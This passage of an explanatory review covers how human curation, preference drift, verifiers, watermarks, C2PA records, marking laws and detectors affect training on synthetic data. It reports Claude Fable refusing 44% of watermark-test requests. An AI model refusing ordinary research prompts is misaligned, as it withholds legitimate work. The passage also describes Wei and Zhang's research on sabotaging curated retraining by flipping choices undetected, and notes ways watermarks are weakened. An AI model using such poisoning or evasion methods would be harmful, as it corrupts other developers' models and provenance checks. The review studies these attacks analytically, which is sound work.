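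Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in real data keeps the model within a fixed distance of that data, while people's average reward still rises. Their guarantee requires more than half of the data to be real when people choose between two outputs, and more than three-quarters when they choose among four. A loop can settle without meeting this requirement, as the two-answer example does with much less real data.

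Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. Each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures and a program kept 2,500 for retraining. When the program favoured pictures that a classifier recognised as planes, the generator ended up making almost nothing else. In a second test, the program favoured pictures the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The number of pictures in each class still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier found some classes easier to recognise than others. Retraining on a mixture of two-thirds real pictures and one-third generated ones kept the numbers roughly equal.

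The second test is more worrying for synthetic media because nobody had asked for fewer pictures of any class. In the same way, people who pick chatbot answers for their confident tone could reduce the share of careful answers without meaning to. But a program made the choices in these tests, so the results don't show how strongly real users prefer one output to another.

### Disagreement and sabotage

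*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to people who, like real users, have different and inconsistent tastes. The loop still converges, but without real data, where it ends up can depend on a tiny difference in preference. In the two-answer example, if A wins 51% of comparisons, it eventually becomes the only answer, and if it wins 49%, it disappears. If half the training data were real, the final shares would be about 50.5% and 49.5%.

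The complete takeover would also be very slow. At a 51% win rate, A would need about 110 rounds to reach a 90% share, and each round requires training a new model. Small preferences are therefore a problem mainly in theory, or for developers who retrain very often.

Some people may choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick the wrong outputs on a rival's platform. They find that the rival's model still moves towards what ordinary users like if the saboteurs' preferences are positively correlated with those users' preferences, but may not if the correlation is negative.

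Strong preferences count for more than mild ones here. Suppose ordinary users choose the correct honey answer 60% of the time, while saboteurs always choose the wrong one. The wrong answer is chosen more often once saboteurs make up more than a sixth of the choosers. Just as many users who sincerely and firmly believe the wrong answer would have the same effect.

Wei and Zhang tested sabotage on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten image classes, with planes at the top. When the users chose honestly, the generator made more and more planes. When the researchers reversed 20% of the choices at random, it still made a reasonable share of the favourites, though results varied widely between runs. When an algorithm selected which 20% to reverse, the generator mostly made pictures from the classes the users ranked lowest.

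The pictures looked about as good as before, so a developer who checked only image quality would have missed the attack. Adding real data moved the class proportions back towards those in the real collection, but not towards what users wanted. Adding real data therefore fails as a defence when the goal is to match users' taste, but it may work well for facts, since a developer would usually want honey advice to match reliable human writing rather than what users enjoy reading.

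One simple attack, which reversed the choices between the most unequal pairs, did about as much damage in a single round as the more elaborate ones. This is a little surprising, since flipping close calls did more harm in the experiment on flipped labels. But the two results don't contradict each other, because Wei and Zhang never tried reversing close calls. Their attacker needs to know users' preferences and reach a large share of the data, and they give no example of a company that has carried out such an attack.

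### Picks from other people's chatbots

Each model discussed so far learned only from the outputs of its own that people picked. But a web crawler collects hand-picked outputs from every popular chatbot, and users of different chatbots may want different things. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's. They found that training one model on more curated data can make it worse at pleasing its own users.

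This can happen in two ways. The simpler one is that the extra curated data includes outputs from the other model, which don't suit the first model's users. The other is that a change to the first model alters the second, whose output then alters the first again, and this feedback can outweigh the original improvement.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the echo with a model that writes captions and one that makes pictures from them. Curation pushes the caption model in a direction its users like, with a direct effect of +1 on their measure of alignment, but the total effect is −0.5 once both models have adjusted to each other. The algebra is correct, but these models would never settle at that balance point. With the example's numbers, any deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both models, so repeated training would carry them further away. The example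 is therefore poor evidence about systems that do settle, although the paper's general argument doesn't depend on it.

An experiment with images is more convincing. It used two generators, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and one with simulated users who preferred cool colours. Each model's training data was initially half real and half curated. The researchers then raised the warm model's curated share to 60%. This raised the warm model's score when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it when much more did.

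The effect was weaker in a test with language. Zhang and colleagues had one copy of a small model summarise long articles and another paraphrase short texts, and trained each only on data from the other. Each copy's score on its own task hardly changed, and each got better at handling the other's kind of text. Conflicting preferences therefore seem to do more harm when both models do the same job, as chatbots would if they answered the same parenting questions for different audiences.

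### When people come to like what they see

All of these theories treat people's preferences as fixed. But someone who reads hundreds of chatbot answers may start to think that good answers sound like that. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the model and its users change together. They describe each output by its features, such as tone or topic, and a user's preference by how much weight each feature gets. Two rules then apply in every round:

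next share of an output = real share of data × its share in real data + synthetic share of data × its current share × boost from people's picks

next preference = (1 − β) × current preference + β × average features of the new model's output

The boost is above 1 for outputs people pick unusually often and below 1 for those they pick less often. The number β sets how fast people's preferences move toward what the model already produces. At 0 they never change, and at 1 they change immediately to match it.

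This can reverse the outcome of the two-answer example. Suppose 80% of a model's answers recommend honey, but people who see both answers choose the honey one only 45% of the time. If preferences were fixed, the correct answer would slowly replace the honey one. The table shows what happens if β is 0.2 and there is no real data.

| Round | Share of answers recommending honey | How often people choose honey over the correct answer |
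|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 45% |
| 1 | 78% | 49% |
| 2 | 78% | 52% |
| 3 | 79% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 56% |

The correct answer gains share for two rounds. By then people have seen so much honey advice that they prefer it, and the honey advice's share climbs towards 100%. When preferences drift, an answer can win because it was common at the start, even if people liked it less at first.

Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They prove that without real data, any possible output could be a resting point, where the model produces only that output and people want only that output. They describe the winner as whichever output has an initial advantage, but their theorem guarantees lock-in only for an output that already makes up more than three-quarters of what the model produces and closely matches what people want. Lock-in can also happen outside those conditions, as in the honey example.

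Their main experiment, which used CIFAR-10 and simulated users, is a weak test of drift. When the users initially wanted planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they wanted cats, cats took over instead. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had about 82% of its weight. Fixed preferences would have produced almost the same result. The researchers also report lock-in at all the other speeds they tried, which again suggests that the strength of the starting preference mostly determined the result.

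With enough real data, the model and its users reach the same outcome regardless of their starting point. When 90% of each round's data was real and evenly split across classes, the classes stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred planes or cats.

The theory guarantees stability only with far more real data than this. Even if people barely preferred one output to another, less than a sixth of the data could be synthetic. With the very strong preferences in the experiment, the limit is about one synthetic picture in ten billion. The system was stable with 10%, so the guarantee is much too strict to be a practical guide.

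The choice of real data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted four less popular classes to keep at least 8% of the output each. When an even mixture of real pictures made up half of the data, the four classes ended at between 5.9% and 7.7%. A mixture that favoured those classes met the target while making up only a third of the data. A developer worried about rare medical facts could similarly pay for pages about them instead of buying more of everything. The method requires the developer to know in advance what is worth protecting.

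### Evidence that preferences drift

The second rule makes an assumption about people, and the most detailed human evidence on it comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

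The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. They suspected that it was relying on the bias to compensate for noise in the labels, and tested this with two artificial sets of labels that had the same 3-point bias. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points. When they were otherwise random, it answered "more sad" for every group. If a model has no way to predict the right answer in a particular case, it will be right most often by always giving the more common one.

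New participants then did the task alongside the biased classifier. They answered first, saw its answer, and could change theirs. Before this, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the classifier, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. By the end, they had moved about three-quarters of the way to the classifier's rate. When people replaced the classifier in the same procedure, the bias did not grow.

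This supports the direction of the drift rule and suggests that drift can be fast. But participants were judging ambiguous faces, and their only feedback was the answers of an AI that the researchers had told them was trained for the task. People may give up a firm belief about honey much less easily. Participants were also judging what was true of a picture, while the theory describes a preference for one kind of answer.

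Wei and colleagues also cite research in which people's opinions on a topic shifted after they used a biased AI writing assistant. This is closer to the concern about synthetic media because it involves language and opinions. They also cite *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) as showing that language models alter the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write with them.

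Altered writing is weaker evidence of altered preferences, because people may accept a suggestion to save time without coming to like the style. But it challenges the theory's assumption that the real data that keeps the loop stable does not change. If people increasingly write with chatbots, newly collected "human" text will shift in the same direction as the models and do less to stabilize the loop.

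The people in these studies judged faces or writing, and none were raters comparing model outputs for a company. A direct test would be to give two groups of raters different chatbots for several weeks and see whether each group came to prefer its own chatbot's style.

### How good a verifier needs to be

Developers who train on synthetic data often check it first with a verifier, a person or model that accepts or rejects each example. The verifier is supposed to judge whether the example is correct, rather than pick a favourite as a user would.

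*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) begins its argument for verifiers with a model that could generate good answers but couldn't reliably pick them out. The researchers trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it proposed 50 answers, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the answer it rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2%.

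How well must a verifier do this? Suppose a fraction p of the synthetic examples are wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. The right examples outnumber the wrong ones after checking if (1 − p) × φ is greater than p × ψ. Rearranged, this means that p must be below

breakdown point = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier trained on unlimited data gets every answer right below this point and every answer wrong above it.

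| Verifier | Right examples kept | Wrong examples kept | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairly good | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Keeps whatever sounds fluent | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Shares a common mistake | 50% | 80% | 38% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a verifier can be far from perfect and still help. The experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos let through 90% of its correct outputs and 56% of its faulty ones. Those rates give a breakdown point of 62%, modestly above the 50% a developer would get with no verifier. The verifier in the last row is worse than none, and the same may be true of a rater who has absorbed false advice about honey, on that one subject.

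The sudden jump from success to failure is a theoretical result. A classifier can learn to give the right answer every time even if only 56% of its training examples are right, because it only has to find the more common label. But a chatbot that copies the proportions in its data would still be wrong 44% of the time.

In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model improved gradually as the verifier got better. Without a verifier, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic examples did worse than the model that had produced them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the old one at a breakdown point of about 65%, which corresponds to a verifier that kept every right answer and about half of the wrong ones. The theory would have predicted a stricter requirement, because the old model's error rate was about 80%. One likely reason for the difference is that wrong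 eigenvalues vary and partly cancel out, whereas the theory has only one wrong answer. A popular mistake about honey is closer to the theory because people who make it give the same wrong answer.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In another experiment, the language model Llama 2 wrote news summaries and the researchers compared ways of choosing which to train on. Choosing those that best matched human-written summaries worked best. Choosing with Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing the summaries most predictable to Llama 2 worked better than either. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn from. It therefore makes sense to measure what a verifier keeps and rejects on a sample with known answers before relying on it.

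### Repeated checking and the verifier's own errors

Feng and colleagues studied one round of checking. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied developers who repeatedly generate data, check it and retrain the model. They found that the model improves at first and then moves towards whatever the verifier treats as correct.

Average height is a simple example. Suppose the true average is 170 cm, but a model based on a few measurements estimates 165. The model generates new heights around 165, and a verifier who believes the average is 172 rejects those that seem too far from it. This removes more short heights than tall ones, so the average of the remaining heights is higher. If each round moves the estimate halfway to 172, it goes from 165 to 168.5, 170.3, 171.1 and 171.6, and approaches 172. The error shrinks from 5 cm to 0.3 cm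 in two rounds, then grows toward 2 cm.

The result is still better than the original estimate, because the verifier was more accurate than the model. If the model had started at 169, the same process would have doubled its error. Yi and colleagues prove that this happens in linear regression if the amount of checked data grows each round. A stricter verifier gets the model to the same estimate faster. More synthetic data removes random error but not the verifier's bias, so the model reaches the true value only if the verifier is unbiased.

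In a simulation with a biased verifier, the estimate moved to the verifier's belief over 60 rounds, as the theory predicts. The tests on more complex models provide stronger evidence for the early improvement than for the later decline. In one, a generator of handwritten digits started with 500 real images, and a verifier kept the most realistic tenth of its output each round. After 40 rounds, the generator was nearly as good as one trained on 60,000 real images (21.2 compared with 17.6 on a measure where lower is better). Without the verifier, its digits degraded badly.

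The best verifier in that test was trained on all 60,000 real images, so its decisions passed information about those images to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains or some decline. In a second test, a small language model improved at summarising news over several rounds and then levelled off. Its verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, so the test couldn't show how a mistaken verifier would affect the results.

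Raters who share a false belief are biased verifiers in this sense. If they approve the synthetic answers for a model's next round of training, the first rounds may remove many errors, and the model will look better on most questions. But on the subjects where the raters are wrong, it will move steadily towards their mistake. A developer can't detect this from the approval rate, which rises as the model comes to agree with the raters. To see the turning point, the developer needs some correct answers from another source.

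## Tracing and filtering synthetic content

If developers knew which pages and labels were machine-generated, they could remove them, limit their share or check them more carefully. Clues to origin include a watermark in the model's output, a signed record attached to a file, a detector's estimate and the date of a page. These clues fail in different circumstances, and none of them shows whether the content is accurate.

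### Text watermarks that favour certain words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software does three things each time the model picks a token:

1. It combines the preceding text with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random and changes as the preceding text changes.
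2. It raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ.
3. It lets the model pick as usual, which now favours green tokens.

Suppose the model has written "Honey can make a baby" and gives "ill" and "sick" a probability of 50% each. If only "ill" is green, a δ of 2 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 88%, a change no reader would notice. But suppose the model has written "Clostridium" and gives "botulinum" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "botulinum" is red and all the alternatives are green, the combined probability of the alternatives rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore does little harm to facts, but it is also hard to detect in them. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) confirms that the test has more statistical power when the model has many plausible next words.

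To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, unmarked text should contain roughly that share of green tokens. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes the test, which compares a z-score with a threshold:

z = (green tokens − γ × all tokens) / √(γ × (1 − γ) × all tokens)

If half of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 4.2, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. The table shows results for the same watermark in other texts.

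| Text | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | 4.2 |
| 20 tokens, unedited | 13 | 1.3 |
| 200 tokens, only a fifth of which offered a real choice | 106 | 0.8 |
| 200 tokens, half of which a person has replaced | 115 | 2.1 |
| 800 tokens, half of which a person has replaced | 460 | 4.2 |

With a threshold of 4, only the first and last texts count as marked. A larger δ would help detect the others, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that a very strong watermark makes the writing worse.

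Watermarks would be attractive for cleaning a pretraining corpus because tests for them rarely flag human writing. At a z-score threshold of 4, the test would wrongly flag about 32,000 of a billion human pages, if its assumptions hold. A detector that doesn't rely on watermarks and has a false positive rate of 1% would flag 10 million. But each company has its own watermark key, and each extra test adds another chance of a mistake. Testing every page against 50 keys could wrongly flag up to 1.6 million pages, which is still far fewer than the detector would.

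Traces of a watermark may also be detectable in a model trained on watermarked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* reports that, in a fine-tuning experiment, researchers with access to the model's weights could detect such training even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A similar test might one day reveal how much of one company's output was used to train another company's model.

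### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the green list with a tournament. In one round, the software draws two candidate words from the model's usual probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding few tokens to score each word 0 or 1. The word with the higher score wins, and if they tie, the software picks one at random.

Suppose the model would normally choose "ill" 70% of the time and "sick" 30%. If only "ill" scores 1, "sick" wins only when both draws produce it, which happens 9% of the time, so "ill" wins 91% of the time. If only "sick" scores 1, "ill" wins 49% of the time. If their scores are equal, "ill" wins 70% of the time. Each of the four combinations of scores is equally likely, so "ill" wins 70% of the time on average, and over a long text the model uses it about as often as it would have without a watermark. But the winning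 word has a score of 1 about 60% of the time instead of 50%, and a detector with the key can add up that excess. Real systems run several rounds with new scores in each, so every word provides more evidence.

SynthID-Text has one mode that preserves the quality of the text and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark, according to Nature Asia's summary of the original paper. The researchers compared about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found no loss of quality in the first mode. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, and reports in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests.

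The same article acknowledges that short passages, facts and most code leave little room for the watermark, and that a complete rewrite removes it. The mark may also be too faint to detect if Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's article. If Claude translates the article, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark even though a person supplied all the ideas. A developer who removed every marked page would therefore lose a Spanish paediatrician's advice about honey if Claude had translated it into English.

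### Who can look for a watermark

Anyone can run a public detector such as Open Pangram, but only someone with the key can test for a watermark. Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and similar groups, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude outputs. Rival developers assembling a web corpus are not on the list. OpenAI is also giving researchers access first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

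A company can still search its corpus for its own watermark, which would help stop its models from learning from their own output. The search would not catch text from other companies' models, which may make the same mistakes about honey. To remove that text too, developers would have to share their detectors or pay a trusted third party to run them.

Outsiders have trouble even confirming that a watermark exists. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by having the model write a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. If the model uses a hidden key, the digits should sway the choice in a consistent direction. Ten initial versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

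In a redesigned version, the probability of Fable's preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points between strings of digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some strings much more often than others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, these refusals made the result inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points. When Anthropic later watermarked the two comparison models, one of them developed a shift about as large as Fable's. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but a regulator would want stronger evidence.

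### What C2PA signs

Images and other files can carry much more detailed records. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, software companies and AI developers. Its records, called Content Credentials, work like this:

1. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a note about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and what edits followed.
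2. The software computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the note.
3. It signs the note with a private cryptographic key that belongs to the company behind the tool.
4. Anyone can use the company's public certificate to check that it signed the note and that the content still matches the hash.

The signature normally belongs to a company, not to the person who took or requested the picture. OpenAI warns that its provenance signals do not identify who created the content or why. The signature also doesn't prove that the picture is true to life. Someone could photograph a synthetic picture on a screen with a signing camera, and the camera would produce a valid record of a real photograph.

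*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a file can lose its provenance record when it is uploaded, downloaded, converted to another format, resized or screenshotted. Anyone can also delete the record on purpose. OpenAI therefore adds a SynthID watermark to the pixels of its images, which is more likely to survive a screenshot but carries less information. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither the record nor the watermark, the result is inconclusive.

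C2PA does very little for text corpora. Its provenance record is attached to the file, so the record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a web page, and the programs that extract text for pretraining would normally discard it anyway. C2PA could be more useful for image datasets if crawlers kept the metadata and websites stopped stripping it.

A provider can also log its outputs and check suspicious content against the log later. According to a summary of the EU's code of practice by the law firm PLMJ, logging suits text, while fingerprinting (storing a compact description of the content) suits audio and images. Neither is enough on its own under the code. Checking a log fails when someone has paraphrased the text, and logging requires the provider to keep some record of what it generated for every user.

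### Marking laws in the EU, China and California

Several governments now require companies to mark synthetic media. As of December 2026, the main duties are:

| Place | What providers must do | Covers text? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark outputs in a machine-readable format | Yes | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| China | Add visible labels and hidden labels in file metadata | Yes | 1 September 2025 |
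| California | Add hidden disclosures and offer a free detection tool | No | 2 August 2026 |

The EU rule is Article 50(2) of the AI Act. The later date applies to systems that were on the market before 2 August, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set this date. The rule exempts very short text, as Information Age reported. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the AI governance writer Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Separately, people who publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label them visibly.

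China's rules also require online platforms to check uploads for hidden labels and warn users about content that is or may be synthetic. In California, the AI Transparency Act applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, so machine-written text needs no mark. An amendment postponed the law from January to August 2026 and also requires large platforms to show users provenance data from January 2027.

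A voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU rule calls for providers to use digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The news-technology body IPTC (2026) observes that only C2PA meets the metadata requirements, although the code doesn't name it. By 18 November, the European Commission counted 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, xAI, Midjourney or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law if they serve the EU market.

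Most evidence of compliance comes from the companies themselves. In early December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models whose text it watermarks worldwide, including old ones such as Opus 3. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes settings such as temperature. OpenAI's approach is narrower. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported in October that the company was marking eligible output in the EU and letting business customers elsewhere opt in. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) adds that editing can weaken the mark, according to OpenAI's own tests.

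Much of the English-language web could therefore remain unmarked. An American content farm that uses ChatGPT doesn't have to opt in. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the software that picks its words, so they can usually switch off a watermark applied at that stage. The law firm Cobalt notes that the EU also doesn't require marks on content that was circulating before 2 August 2026, though the Commission recommends adding them where technically feasible.

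### Detectors as corpus filters

For everything without a mark, developers have to rely on detectors. Suppose a share s of pages is synthetic, and a detector catches a share c of those pages but wrongly flags a share f of human ones. After the developer removes every flagged page,

synthetic share of what remains = s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to a corpus in which 24% of pages are synthetic, the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for August 2026.

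| Synthetic pages caught | Human pages wrongly removed | Synthetic share of what remains | Human share of what the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 72% | 4.5% | 8% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% | 14% | 6% |
| 36% | 1% | 17% | 8% |

The second row uses the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text. The last row uses the 36% sensitivity they found for other languages, so the same filter would leave much more synthetic text in a Swahili or Polish corpus than in an English one.

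The synthetic pages that remain after filtering are also the ones that look most human, perhaps because the newest models wrote them or a person edited them. This may be acceptable if the developer mainly wants to avoid repetitive prose, but the filtering doesn't help with a false claim about honey in an article that reads well.

Developers might also overestimate their detectors. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, examined DetectRL, a popular collection of human and machine-made texts for training and testing detectors. In 98.5% of its texts from a Claude model, they found giveaway patterns such as an opening "Here is a 10 sentence abstract" or a refusal to do the task. A detector they trained on this data used these patterns as a shortcut. It could score well on the benchmark but miss a web page whose publisher had deleted the first line.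 A saboteur can also get a human text flagged as machine-made by adding such a phrase.

### Which human writers a filter removes

Even when a detector's false positive rate is only 1%, the mistakes fall mostly on certain kinds of writer. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English-language exam. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, but classified essays by American schoolchildren accurately. Several of the detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words, which are more predictable. Newer detectors make fewer mistakes overall, but Open Pangram still had a false positive rate of 28.5% on old pages that mixed English with another language.

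Such a filter could do more damage than the text it removes. In the earlier example, a view appears in 10% of human writing, and models under-represent it because they run at a temperature of 0.8. By Marchi and colleagues' equation, the view's share would eventually fall to 8.8% if the corpus stayed 24% synthetic. The detector that catches half of synthetic pages would raise this to 9.4%, and the one that catches 90% would raise it to 9.9%.

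These figures assume that the filter is equally likely to wrongly remove a human page whether or not it expresses the view. Suppose the view appears mostly on bilingual pages, and the filter wrongly removes 28.5% of the human pages that express it but only 1% of other human pages. The view's share of the human text then falls from 10% to 7.4% before synthetic text has any effect. Developers can check for this by running a detector on old pages from different countries, professions and communities, and comparing the share it removes from each.

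Filtering out synthetic content can make a corpus less accurate, even if the detector makes no mistakes. In the search experiment by Yu and colleagues, the polished synthetic pages were more accurate than the originals, and 62% of the final collection was correct. Removing every synthetic page would have left only the originals, of which 52% were correct.

### Whether filtering prevents collapse

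Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran the most direct test in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They repeatedly fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text and on continuations written by the previous model. Without any human continuations, both models got worse over nine rounds. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59 in one version, and the variety of SmolLM2's writing fell by about 70% in another.

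The researchers then mixed human and synthetic text without telling the training program which was which. They trained a detector to estimate the probability q that a text was machine-made. Its accuracy was 95% on familiar kinds of text and 86% on new subjects and an unfamiliar model. Instead of deleting whatever the detector flagged, they sampled texts for the next round with

weight = (1 − q)^b

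where b is at least 1 and sets how strongly the sampling favours human-looking text. With b = 1, a text with a q of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a q of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, so the first is 90 times as likely to be drawn. With b = 2, it is 8,100 times as likely. A doubtful text still has some chance of getting in, so one wrong guess by the detector doesn't exclude a human writer completely.

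With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, the models trained on all of it got worse, while those trained on the weighted sample did not. Weighting lowered GPT-2's final perplexity by 26% in the version where the model had deteriorated most. In the other three comparisons with this mixture, it lowered perplexity by only 1.5% to 4.5%.

Surprisingly, the weighted sample also beat a perfect filter that kept only the human text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but the amount of training might also explain it. Counting repeats, the weighted sample had 50% more examples than the whole mixture, and so about three times as many as the human half. A fairer test would give every model the same number of training steps.

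The experiment shows that an imperfect detector can stop a small model from deteriorating when plenty of human text remains in the pool. It is weaker evidence about pretraining on today's web, because text by GPT-2 is much easier to recognise than text by a 2026 chatbot, and in the unfiltered runs it became even easier to recognise as the models got worse. Every round also used the same human articles, whereas a developer has to find new ones.

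*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) selects data by its effect on the next model instead of its origin. In the example of heights, the filter would keep the invented heights that move the estimated average back towards a trusted one. The paper proves that a strong enough pull prevents collapse, and tests the idea on simple distributions such as the bell curve. According to the abstract, this works without growing samples, but the proof assumes that the random error in each round shrinks to zero, which the paper justifies by letting the samples grow. The filter also needs good examples to learn from, and biased ones will make it pull the model towards their bias.

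### Archives from before ChatGPT

Developers can screen older text by its collection date instead of using a detector. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive recorded when they collected each page, so a copy from October 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's output. These dates are much more reliable than the date printed on a page, which a publisher can change. Some old pages contain machine translation or text from earlier generators, but old pages have far less synthetic text than recent ones.

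Dated archives give developers a stock of human writing to keep in every training mixture, and theory suggests that keeping it there is enough to prevent runaway error in many cases. Developers can also use the archives to estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human text, although that estimate becomes less reliable if people start to write more like chatbots.

Archives can't supply information about later developments. A model trained only on pages up to October 2022 would have no information about the antibody injection that US regulators approved in July 2023 to protect babies from the respiratory virus RSV, or about newer laws, software and slang. Archives also preserve old mistakes and leave out most private or paywalled writing. Adding recent pages to an old archive brings back the problem of identifying which of them are synthetic.

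Pages from between late 2022 and late 2026 are the hardest to sort, because a chatbot could have written them and most are too old to carry a watermark. Developers have to rely on detectors, what they know about the publisher, or written assurances from data sellers.

### Documentation for datasets

A developer who downloads a ready-made dataset depends on its makers to say where the contents came from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. The group's catalogue also lists the creators, the original sources and any models that generated the text.

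These error rates show that basic facts get lost as people copy, combine and rename datasets, though they cover only licences and don't measure how often datasets contain undisclosed synthetic text. Synthetic origin is probably easier to lose than a licence, because it may never have been known. Some of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues kept suspicious answers with the rest, and someone who later downloads such data can't tell which answers were suspected.

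Useful documentation would describe individual examples as well as the whole dataset. If each example's entry listed its source, collection date, generating model (if any), and every later rewriting step, a developer could remove everything that came from a faulty model and see when a hundred articles are rewrites of one page. A developer can't work out what to remove from a general statement such as "this dataset contains some synthetic text."

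### Records for human feedback

Preference labels rarely come with records of how they were made, because standard training doesn't need them. But the company that runs the rating screen could easily store other details with each choice, such as a code for the rater, the version of the instructions, the models that wrote the answers, the pages the rater opened and any chatbot the rater used.

Suppose three raters approve the honey remedy. Their approvals would look like three independent judgements unless the company had records of what each rater consulted. The company might find from those records that two of them had read rewrites of the same article and the third had pasted the answers into a chatbot. It could then ask for new labels from people who hadn't used those sources. If it discovered that a website was unreliable, it could find every label that had depended on the site. It could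 also use questions with known answers to test whether raters who searched did better than those who didn't.

Watermarks could help detect chatbot use in the written reasons that some projects require from raters. Suppose a reason has 60 tokens and the rater's chatbot uses the green-list scheme above, with 65% green tokens. The z-score would be only 2.3. Pooling 50 reasons from the same rater would raise it to about 16 if a chatbot had written all of them, and to about 4 if it had written a quarter. The company would need access to the chatbot's detector, and it couldn't use watermarks to check the raters' clicks, which contain no text.

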